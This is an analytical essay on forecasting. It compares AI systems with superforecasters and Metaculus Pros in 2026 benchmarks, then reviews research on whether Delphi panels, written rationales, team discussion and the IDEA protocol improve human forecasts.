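In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's ranked highest, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute gave this result particular weight because market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

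"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, and small samples often can't rule out a real difference either. The p-value for Cassi's overall score was 0.41, so the data gave almost no sign of a difference, but it was about 0.15 for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. The report also cautioned that FRI had last collected superforecasts in 2024. The AI systems therefore answered different questions from the superforecasters, and FRI had to adjust the scores for difficulty. FRI judged the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

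Later that month, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objected that FRI was comparing constantly improving AI systems with a snapshot of people who had worked largely alone in July 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise often. It also complained that FRI's new report left out the earlier finding about GPT-4.5, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting independently or just repackaging market prices.

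Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market but no better, and it listed market trackers as a main source in its rationales. Superforecasters, by contrast, put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100% when the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. AI systems that follow the market are a reasonable worry, since they will also repeat its mistakes. But the September example is weak evidence that superforecasters have better judgment, because a correct forecast of 100% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.006 compared with a forecast of 92%.

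In August, Dominus addressed the question of repackaged prices by comparing 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. The analysis found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Such a correction is necessary because, among hundreds of entries with no real advantage, a few would beat the market by luck. This is how the main scores on market questions compared at the time:

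| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FRI's own models, no price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| FRI's own models, price shown | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best entry | 76.6 | 0.055 |

The 442 did worse than the price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus is not quite right to say they did worse than the price they were shown, which was ten days older and noticeably less accurate. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 69 beat the price shown, although some of those leads could be luck. The later price was an especially hard standard for entrants without web access. Even so, most entrants did not improve on the price they were given.

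Cassi's best entry and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market convincingly. Tested on their own, without the correction, both did significantly better than the due-date price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to test these two separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is good for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, because FRI had singled out its system for ranking so high on much the same data, and an entry picked for its high score has probably had some luck.

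The superforecasters' result is limited too, because it comes from a single round in which 39 people forecast once, and only 57 of the market questions have been resolved. On those, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. They had also seen the older price, and some mentioned it in their rationales, so they were not forecasting independently of the market either. But they seem to have improved on the price, which few AI entrants have done.

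In June 2026, the company Vaticinus Research had reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, which covers 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found that leading models added almost no information to the market price and that newer models added no more than older ones, while the superforecasters in the 2024 round had added far more. The case for AI is stronger on dataset questions, where forecasters see a statistic's current value but have no crowd forecast to copy. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on FRI's preliminary leaderboard for these questions, although the questions involve looking up data and calculating base rates, which suits AI models particularly well.

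A change in the published scores doesn't always mean that the forecasts changed. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score on the same 2024 forecasts had dropped to 75.6. According to Dominus, it fell because scores also depend on how hard the whole pool of questions is, and the pool had become harder.

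Many of the people arguing about these results have a commercial interest in them. Good Judgment benefits if superforecasters stay ahead of AI models, while Cassi and other AI forecasting companies benefit if they don't. Lightning Rod (2026) has promoted its model by citing how close it came to superforecasters. These interests make comparisons by organisations that sell neither kind of forecast more valuable, but they are no reason to dismiss the companies' evidence.

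FRI planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 snapshot. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July report as evidence that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters.

### When the human forecasts are hidden

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids several of these problems. In its spring 2026 tournament, it gave the same 99 questions to AI systems, or bots, and to ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the site, whom it calls Pros. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about superforecasters working alone. Each team's forecast on a yes/no question was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus chose the AI team's ten bots by their results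 on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get in.

Metaculus scores the teams head to head. For a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. An average of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for instance 61% instead of 50%. These are the results so far:

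| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, gives the latest figure. The Pros were still ahead in both 2026 tournaments, but their leads were much smaller than chance alone could produce. In summer, the p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so neither side has shown that it is better. Good Judgment wrote in July that the Pros had won every comparison by a large margin, which was a fair description of most earlier tournaments but no longer holds.

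Even with the Pros' forecasts hidden, a bot could find a market price for a similar question elsewhere. The bots also had a small timing advantage, because they forecast in the last hour and a half of the three days the Pros had for each question. But the Pros were current human experts answering the same questions over the same period, so nobody had to adjust scores across different sets of questions. This makes the Metaculus result better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench ranking.

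The best individual forecasters are still mostly human. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring, but only six in summer. According to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in summer, far below the team of the best ten. When a team includes so many weaker bots, their shared mistakes can move the median.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people and bots. In August, they held five of the top ten places in the summer standings, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now considers them close. Still, de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, which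 are less rigorous than a direct contest.

Nearly all of these results concern whether events will happen within a few months. Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts instead, such as the chance of a recession if a particular party wins an election. FRI found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 believed that AI still trailed top superforecasters on them.

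## When written reasons are added: the Delphi experiments

The Delphi method can supply the reasons that a median or a market price leaves out, and researchers have tested it on people since the 1960s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its repeated rounds with controlled feedback in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. The method became widely known in 1964, when Helmer and Theodore Gordon published a long-range forecast of scientific and technological breakthroughs. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, called the name somewhat misleading because little about the procedure was oracular.

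### How RAND designed the method

In a typical exercise, panellists answer a questionnaire privately, without knowing who else is taking part. The organizers then send them a summary of the answers, usually the median and quartiles (the values that enclose the middle half), and panellists answer again. After two or more rounds, the organizers take the median of the last answers as the group's answer.

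RAND's researchers chose each feature to avoid a problem with committees. According to Dalkey, the person who talks the most has a strong influence on a committee's opinion, although talking a lot has very little to do with knowing a lot. Anonymity weakens that influence. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, adds that people are unwilling to abandon opinions they have stated in public. Controlled feedback cuts out talk that serves personal or group interests and doesn't help with the question. The organizers calculate the group's answer as a median, so panellists don't have to agree with it, and the estimate of someone who holds out against the majority still counts.

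The original design also included reasons. Panellists with extreme answers explained them, and the organizers rewrote the explanations to give them all equal weight. This keeps the evidence and removes the advantage of eloquence, though it depends on the organizers to summarize fairly. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) notes that in practice the feedback in RAND's experiments was usually statistical. Many of the early results therefore concern feedback that contained only numbers.

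In the largest early tests, held in 1968, 14 groups of 11 to 30 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style factual questions. More often than not, anonymous feedback made a group's estimate more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made it less accurate. RAND later gave eight groups of about 20 students 40 questions about the near future, 32 of which it could eventually score. These groups improved on about the same proportion of questions as the earlier groups had with almanac facts, so feedback seems to help even when the answer doesn't exist yet.

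Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups beat "statistical groups", two in which they lost and two in which they tied. Members of a statistical group answer separately and researchers combine their answers, so Delphi usually beat the tougher benchmark of averaging without any exchange. The tally doesn't show how large the gains were or separate the effect of sharing reasons from that of sharing numbers. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi often differed from the original, for example in the panellists' expertise and the feedback they received.

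Some of the improvement may also come from thinking again. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, a 1989 experiment, existing work groups forecast sales using four techniques. All four did better than the average of the members' earlier forecasts, but one of the two largest improvements came in the first round of Delphi. In a standard Delphi, panellists haven't seen anyone else's answers at that point, so feedback probably can't explain that improvement. When the organizers of three medical Delphi surveys asked participants why they had changed their scores, they most often said they'd had time to reflect.

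### A relevant fact helped more than finer statistics

If panellists learn from feedback, better information should help them more than a more detailed summary of the group's opinions. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested both kinds of feedback with 20 general-knowledge questions. In one exercise, adding individual percentiles to the usual median and quartiles did not improve accuracy. In the other, adding a relevant fact improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers.

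A fact can give people information that the group's opinions don't contain, whereas percentiles describe those same opinions in more detail. For example, knowing a country's population can help someone estimate how many cars it has, but learning that 80% of the panel guessed below ten million adds little if they already know the median and quartiles.

This suggests that rationales could help, since they can also contain facts. But the organizers of the RAND experiment chose facts they knew to be relevant, whereas a panellist's rationale might contain a mistake or a fact that everyone already knows. The experiment therefore shows how useful a good rationale could be, and ordinary ones may well be less useful.

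Most Delphi panellists didn't get even that chance. In *Delphi* (1991), Rowe, Wright and Fergus Bolger concluded that the usual feedback was too limited. They judged that the method might avoid some of the harm that committees do, but that it also took away members' chance to learn from one another, which tended to cancel out the benefit.

### Fewer changes of mind, but better ones

Rowe and Wright directly compared written reasons with numerical feedback in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques* (1996). Participants forecast economic and political events and could then revise their forecasts. In one condition they answered again without any feedback. In another they saw averages of the group's forecasts, and in a third they read other people's reasons but saw no averages.

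People who read reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts, but when they did, they became more accurate, which was not true in the other two conditions. A 2014 blog summary of the research, *the delphi technique as forecasting*, reports that accuracy also improved most in this group.

Fewer changes can produce a larger improvement. Suppose people who see a median change 40 out of 100 forecasts, making 22 better and 18 worse, while people who read reasons change only 20, making 15 better and 5 worse. If the changes are all about the same size, reading reasons helps more, with a net gain of ten forecasts compared with four for seeing the median.

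Reasons may work this way because they help readers recognize evidence they already have, as in the earlier example of the senator who switches sides. Stubbornness could also explain why people made fewer changes, but it wouldn't explain why those changes were better.

The result fits less well with Yaniv's suggestion that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it. If that were the cause, seeing reasons should make people change their answers more. In a 2005 experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek, which Bolger and colleagues cite, giving reasons did make people much more willing to accept advice, and written reasons worked better than reasons given face to face. Both findings could be right, because readers can accept good reasons and dismiss bad ones. The average change will therefore depend on how many good reasons there are.

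In Rowe and Wright's experiment, the people who read reasons saw no averages, so their better revisions may have come partly from not having a median to drift towards. There is some evidence that seeing statistics draws people's opinions together. When the organizers of a real Delphi survey gave some experts only rationales and others rationales with statistics, the two groups changed their opinions to a similar degree, but agreement fell among the experts who saw only rationales. The survey didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show which group's answers were better.

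### Why rationales had little effect on football forecasts

An experiment published in 2011 by Bolger and other researchers was less encouraging. People forecast Australian rules football matches in a Delphi exercise, and adding rationales to the feedback had little effect. Better rationales tended to accompany more accurate forecasts, so readers could have used a rationale's quality to help judge who was right, but they made little use of it.

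Bolger and colleagues later suggested that the rationales people write in real Delphi groups, including this one, are sometimes not very persuasive, which may be why they failed to persuade people here. But in their own 2023 experiment, people rarely changed their answers even when given rationales that the researchers considered quite persuasive, so more persuasive writing does not seem to be enough.

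Low expertise is another possible explanation. If everyone on a panel follows football casually, most rationales will mention things the others already know, such as a team's recent results or an injured star. Readers would then be right not to change their forecasts. This would fit RAND's finding that a relevant fact improved accuracy while finer statistics did not. If this explanation is right, a panel of specialists with different knowledge could benefit much more from the same procedure.

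Readers may also have paid more attention to the majority than to the arguments. Even when panellists are anonymous, they can see how many people hold an opinion. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed social psychology research and concluded that consensus strongly influences a panel's final answer, which can reduce accuracy when a minority is right. They also warned that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status when it is not a valid sign of expertise. But the 2023 experiment suggests that majority pressure is also an incomplete explanation, because its participants always faced a two-to-one majority against them and seldom gave way.

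Small experiments can also miss a real but modest benefit. Members of a Delphi group influence one another, so researchers have to treat each group, not each person, as one independent observation. Bolger and colleagues calculated that an experiment comparing groups of five with groups of nine would need 60 groups of each size, or 840 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference. Few Delphi experiments have come close to that size.

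A more serious problem is that the researchers scored the football forecasts against what expert pundits expected, not against who won. This prevents a lucky bounce from counting against a well-reasoned forecast, but a panellist who spotted a weakness the pundits had missed would lose marks for acting on it. The link between good rationales and accurate forecasts may partly show that people who reasoned like pundits also forecast like them. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence that rationales fail to improve forecasts of actual results.

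### Which panellists have to move

Bolger and Wright argue that Delphi can improve on the first round only if less accurate panellists change their opinions more than more accurate ones do, and generally move towards the truth. Becker's networks improved in the same way when less accurate people gave more weight to their neighbours' opinions.

For yes/no answers, the requirement is stricter than it may seem. Let r be the share of panellists who are right at first, a the share of those who then switch to the wrong answer, and b the share of the others who switch to the right one. The change in the share who are right is

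(1 − r)b − ra

If 65 out of 100 panellists are right, 35 are wrong, and 10% of each group switch answers, then on average 6.5 people move to the wrong answer and 3.5 to the right one. For the panel's accuracy to stay the same, the people who are wrong must switch 1.86 times (65/35) as often as the people who are right. The more panellists are right at the start, the higher this ratio must be for another round to help.

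Dalkey found signs of such discernment in RAND's experiments. How much people changed their answers in the second round depended on their distance from the group's median and from the true answer, which nobody had shown them. One explanation is that people who know less are also less confident and change their answers more easily. In the football experiment, less confident people were more likely to change their forecasts, which supports part of this explanation.

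Bolger and colleagues simulated the other panellists so they could study the question without recruiting hundreds of groups. They first asked 30 people for yes/no answers and rationales on ten short-term questions, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks. Then 252 other people answered the same questions, wrote a rationale and stated how confident they were. Each read between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers with their rationales, and could then revise their responses. Two thirds of the answers they saw always disagreed with their own.

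Even in the condition with the most revision, people changed just over one answer in ten. Accuracy did not improve overall, because about as many changes were for the worse as for the better. People who scored higher on a test of actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, changed their answers more often. Unlike in the football experiment, less confident people did not change their answers more often.

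Bolger and colleagues suggest that participants may have judged the rationales in a way that favoured the answers they had already given. That may be true, but holding firm was also more reasonable here than in a real panel. Participants faced the same two-to-one opposition whether they were right or wrong, so the size of the majority was no evidence of which answer was correct. By contrast, an honest count of their first answers would have shown a majority for the correct answer on eight of the ten questions.

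There is also weak evidence that reading the rationales helped. On most questions, more people switched to the right answer than away from it, even though the people who were right usually outnumbered those who were wrong. So the people who were wrong must generally have switched at a higher rate. Since the majority was uninformative, either the arguments or people's private doubts must have caused this difference. But on one question, many more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one, which offset much of the gain on the others.

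Ten questions can establish little when a single one matters so much. Everyone forecast the same ten events, so one surprising outcome affected the whole sample at once. Bolger and colleagues consider their sample large enough to give some confidence in the results, and it did include many people, but solving this problem would require more questions rather than more participants.

Their measure of accuracy also counted only switches between yes and no. Suppose someone is 80% sure an event will happen, reads a good argument against it and becomes only 55% sure. The answer is still yes, so this person counts as unchanged. But if the event doesn't happen, the person's Brier score has improved from 0.64 to 0.30. An experiment that asks for probabilities and scores them can detect this learning, and also lets readers move part of the way towards an argument they find only partly convincing.

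### How many rationales a reader can take in

A large panel is more likely to include someone who knows something important, but it also produces more text for everyone to read. In *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021) looked for the point at which reading becomes a burden, using the same 252 participants. The simulated groups had 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 members, including the participant. In half the groups, everyone on the same side gave the same argument in different words, while in the other half each side had up to three different arguments.

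Participants rated the workload at a median of 53 out of 100, about the same as for computer work or video games in other studies that used the same questionnaire. Larger groups did not make the task feel harder overall. In the groups of 19, though, participants who read varied arguments rated the workload about seven points higher than those who read repeated ones. Interest and enjoyment were highest in the groups of 13. The average time that people took, in minutes, suggests that some readers may have begun to skim:

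| Group size | One argument per side | Several arguments per side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 41 | 49 |
| 10 | 50 | 35 |
| 13 | 45 | 58 |
| 16 | 49 | 50 |
| 19 | 63 | 47 |

With varied arguments, people took longest in groups of 13 and less time in groups of 16 and 19, although the larger groups had more to read. Belton and colleagues think people in these larger groups switched to a simpler way of handling the material. Each average comes from only about 25 people, whose times varied widely, so the individual figures are not very reliable. The shorter time in groups of 10, for instance, has no obvious explanation.

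Changes of answer followed a different pattern, becoming less common between groups of 7 and 10 and then more common in larger groups. Bolger and colleagues did not record what people read, but they speculate that people weighed the arguments in the smallest groups, struggled with the amount of text in somewhat larger ones, and followed the majority in the largest. If so, people on a large panel could revise their answers more often while reading less.

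Belton and colleagues conclude that groups of up to 19 do not overload or discourage participants. This is fair for short answers like these, but even the largest groups gave no more than six distinct arguments, so participants who read 18 answers were mostly reading the same points again. Eighteen different arguments, each with its own evidence, could be much more demanding, and so could the long rationales that specialists write.

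When rationales repeat each other, readers may count the same evidence several times, which can make their forecasts less accurate. Organizers of large panels can merge repeated rationales to prevent this and to save reading time. Belton and colleagues recommend doing so for panels much larger than 20, while keeping as many of the arguments as possible.

Panellists' own ratings are a poor measure of whether the rationales helped them. More than 68% of participants rated the helpfulness of the other answers above the middle of the scale, and about half rated the group's influence on them above the middle, yet they changed very few answers. Some may have become more or less confident without changing their answers, and others may have enjoyed reading arguments that had no effect on them.

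Nobody has established which group size gives the most accurate forecasts. Bolger and colleagues found only two earlier experiments that compared Delphi groups of different sizes. In one, from 1982, larger groups were slightly less accurate and more confident, but there were at most seven groups of each size. The other, from 1975, had only one group of each size and found no consistent pattern.

### Agreement is a poor sign of accuracy

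Organizers often end a Delphi survey when the panellists agree. In RAND's 1968 experiments, groups whose first answers were more spread out made larger errors on average, so a wide initial spread was a useful warning. But agreement is much less reassuring once panellists have seen a summary of one another's answers, because answers tend to converge whether or not anyone has learned anything.

Agreement may not mean much even when people answer separately. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgment, compared experts' estimates with the true values. He reported in *Wisdom or Madness* (2025) that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed. These were not Delphi panels, and RAND's students were answering general-knowledge questions, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Cooke's result is more relevant to anyone who consults specialists,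 who may agree because they share training and data.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, warns that experts' estimates of quantities sometimes contain errors so extreme that the average may never stabilize, however many experts contribute. A median is much less sensitive to a few extreme estimates, which supports RAND's decision to use it.

Organizers can instead try to create conditions in which changes of opinion are likely to be improvements. Wright and Rowe (2011), in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, list four: a varied group, protection for minority opinions against pressure to conform, easy exchange of information, and readers who can evaluate the reasoning behind the advice. Anonymity and written rationales help to protect minority opinions and exchange information. Organizers can make the group varied through their choice of whom to invite,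 but how well readers judge an argument depends on what they already know.

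## Discussion in forecasting teams and small groups

A Delphi panellist who doubts a written argument usually can't question the person who wrote it. In a live discussion they can, and the other person can defend the argument or drop it. But discussion may also give too much influence to the people who talk most, which is the problem RAND designed the Delphi method to avoid. The best-known test of whether discussion is worth that risk took place in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011.

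### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five university-based groups compete to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and ran experiments on them while they forecast. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years and their 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

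In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone, to forecast alone while able to see the distribution of other people's forecasts without the reasoning behind them, or to join teams of up to 25 people. Team members used a website to share news, explain their forecasts and criticize one another's reasoning. Within each arrangement, the researchers also randomly assigned people to about 45 minutes of training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. The second year kept only solo forecasting and teams, with or without the probability training.

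Because the researchers assigned training and teams separately, averaging over the training conditions isolates the effect of the teams. The table does this for questions that stayed open for at least a month, with Brier scores halved to match the modern scale:

| Year and condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.148 |
| Year 1, alone with a view of the crowd | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
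| Year 1, team | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.108 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.220 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| Year 2, team | 0.195 | 0.150 | 0.080 |

In the middle two weeks, team members' Brier scores were 17% lower in the first year and 20% lower in the second than those of people working alone. Probability training improved scores in the same period by about 0.02, roughly half as much as teams. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* reported a team advantage of about 10%, close to the gap in the first week but well below the gap near the deadline.

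Seeing the crowd's forecasts helped too, but only by about 0.01. In the first week, team members were barely ahead of people who could see those forecasts. After that, they were ahead by about 0.025, as one would expect if teams helped mainly by passing on news. Someone working alone may check a question once and miss a later development, but a team needs only one member to notice it and post a link.

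The results for calibration and discrimination, the two components of accuracy, fit this explanation. Working in teams significantly improved calibration in the second year, but the effect was small. Test results from Mellers and colleagues imply that whether forecasters worked in a team or alone accounted for less than 1% of the variation in their calibration and about 7% of the variation in their discrimination. Team members were mainly better at telling which events would happen, so they seem to have done more than reduce their overconfidence.

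These are all scores of individual forecasters, though, and the average individual score improves when people converge, even if nobody learns anything. Convergence can also improve individuals' discrimination, because it averages out some of their random errors. It probably doesn't explain the whole team effect, since people who could see the crowd's forecasts could also converge, yet gained much less. But we can't tell from individual scores whether a team's average forecast is more accurate than the average of equally many people working alone, which is the comparison that matters most for a crowd forecast.

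### What the teams had besides reasons

Reading rationales was only one of several advantages that team members had over people working alone. They received extra training in how to explain forecasts, criticize constructively and maintain standards of evidence. A leaderboard showed how their team ranked, so they may have tried harder to avoid letting teammates down. They also revised their forecasts slightly more often, making an average of 1.5 forecasts per question in the first year, compared with 1.3 for people working alone.

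Mellers and colleagues partly ruled out the last explanation by showing that the team effect was still significant after they adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated. They could not make similar adjustments for effort or for the news that teammates shared. Members who wrote more comments were more accurate, with correlations of about 0.2 in both years, but keen forecasters may both comment more and research more. The experiment is strong evidence that joining a team helps people forecast, but much weaker evidence that they learned from one another's arguments.

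Teams could also be wrong together. In September 2011, the tournament's organizers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20% and lowered their forecasts over the following weeks. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved yes. On this question, trained teams had an average Brier score of 0.72, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. One surprise is weak evidence about teams in general, but it illustrates how sharing information can make everyone more confident in the same wrong answer.

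The results from the project's most famous teams are even harder to interpret. After the first year, the researchers took the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put 60 of them into five teams of 12. In the second year, their average Brier score in the middle two weeks of a question was 0.095, compared with 0.140 for ordinary teams with probability training. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, while ordinary team members made 1.6.

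None of the top forecasters were assigned to work alone in the second year, so the gap combines the effects of selection, extra effort and good teammates. Their results did not slip back towards the average, which suggests that their first-year success was not mostly luck. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, concluded that both the choice of people and their working conditions had contributed. A superforecaster team's record is therefore a poor guide to what discussion would do for an ordinary group.

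### Private estimates before and after a discussion

Researchers at the University of Melbourne took part in the same tournament programme with a more structured method, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each person first investigates a question alone and gives a private estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The group then sees everyone's anonymous estimates and reasons and discusses them, while a facilitator asks for counterarguments and clears up misunderstandings. Everyone then gives a second private estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically, often by averaging them.

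The IDEA protocol keeps two features of the Delphi method, private answers and the freedom to disagree, but also lets participants question each other. It records their first forecasts, so researchers can measure what changed after discussion. On the tournament's geopolitical questions, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion made the estimates somewhat less independent, but that the groups' greater accuracy made up for this.

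Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tracked the change in more detail. They asked 76 people, most with a background in ecology, to predict measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. The researchers randomly divided them into eight groups, which discussed the questions by email. Fifty-eight people completed both rounds, and the answers to 13 questions eventually became known.

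Participants typically changed their best estimate on only three of the 13 questions, and about two thirds of those changes were improvements. Of the 44 people who changed at least one estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The group averages improved less. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate, but a typical group's average improved on only 52% of the questions where it changed, barely above chance. This gap between individual and group improvement is familiar, but here few people changed their answers, so the averages couldn't move far.

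Calibration also improved. People's 80% ranges are well calibrated if they contain the true value 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges contained it 69% of the time before the discussion and 77% afterwards, without getting wider. With 13 questions, that is a change from nine correct ranges to ten, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

Some of the largest gains had little to do with persuasion. One question asked how many starfish divers would count, on average, in a two-minute survey of a particular reef. One participant answered 60, realized during the discussion that this was a mistake and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues attribute most of the very large improvements on this question to clearing up what it meant. A clearer question might have prevented such errors without any discussion. They also note that the study had no group that answered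 twice without discussion, so taking a second look may have helped too.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

The largest use of the IDEA protocol is repliCATS, a project in which groups estimate the chance that a published social science finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes how the project assessed 3,000 findings in 18 months. To check the method, five groups of five people assessed 25 findings that other researchers had already tried to replicate.

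The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings (84%). Earlier surveys and prediction markets scored between 58% and 86% on different sets of findings. When a finding that replicated was paired with one that didn't, the one that replicated had the higher forecast 94% of the time. These figures measure only the accuracy of the final forecasts, so they can't show how much the discussion contributed.

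*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared the two rounds of the same experiment. Participants spent about 15 minutes reading each finding and forecasting alone, and then about 15 minutes discussing it. After the discussion, their average Brier score improved by 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.04), and 20 of the 25 people became more accurate. Of the 625 forecasts, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same.

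Convergence alone could have improved the average Brier score, but the groups' averages must also have moved towards the right answer. The forecasts that improved moved 13 percentage points towards the right answer on average, and those that got worse moved 11 points away from it. Across all 625 forecasts, the net movement was about 3 points in the right direction. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards their group's average, there would have been no net movement.

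Since the forecasts pointed the right way on most findings, groups could have moved them in the right direction just by becoming more confident in what they already believed, without anyone learning a new fact. But participants' comments suggest that some did learn something. One person lowered a forecast from 75% to 40% after hearing evidence against the study's premise and learning that its authors had run many tests on an existing dataset. According to Wintle and colleagues, the most common role of discussion was to correct or clarify what the finding was.

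People who rated their own expertise lower improved more, and people who rated it higher changed their forecasts less. The less accurate people in Becker's networks also changed their answers more.

Some of the gain may have come from prior knowledge of the replication results, which were already public. Most participants were psychologists attending a conference on improving their field. The researchers left out ten findings that had received media attention and asked anyone confident of knowing a result to stay out of the discussion, but people who half remembered a result may still have passed it on. Nobody can look up the answer in ordinary forecasting, so Fraser and colleagues are right to be cautious about the exact accuracy. Like the reef study, the experiment also lacked a group that made a second forecast without discussion.

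### Why four small groups can beat a crowd of thousands

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event in a Buenos Aires auditorium eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first had 20 seconds to answer each question alone. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone, including the four they had not discussed.

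The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. Members' revised estimates had 31% less individual error than their first ones. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging second answers instead of first ones reduced the error by less than 3%, so answering twice explains very little of the gain. But people also had an extra minute to think about each question they discussed, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of discussion from that of extra time.

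It may seem impossible for 20 people to beat 1,400, but a large crowd removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If most people underestimate a building's height, adding more of them won't correct the average. The expected squared error of an average of n independent answers is

shared error² + (variance of individual answers)/n

Suppose a building is 100 metres tall and people's guesses average 80. The average of even an enormous crowd will have a squared error of about 400. Suppose also that groups of five, after talking, give answers that average 90 and have a variance of 625. One group's answer has an expected squared error of 100 + 625 = 725, which is worse than the crowd's. Averaging the answers of four separate groups reduces this to about 100 + 156 = 256, which is better. To beat a large crowd, discussion needs to reduce the shared error, and there must be enough separate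 groups for their other errors to mostly cancel out.

Navajas and colleagues found that the answers groups agreed on had less shared error than the average of their members' first estimates. Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but moved the groups further apart, so combining revised estimates worked better when they came from different groups. The average of five revised estimates, each from a separate group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates.

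The reef study offers less support for this idea. When Hemming and colleagues combined the second estimates of all 58 people from the eight groups, the combined estimates were no more accurate than a typical group's. The specialists may have shared errors that they did not correct in discussion, although 13 questions are too few to be sure.

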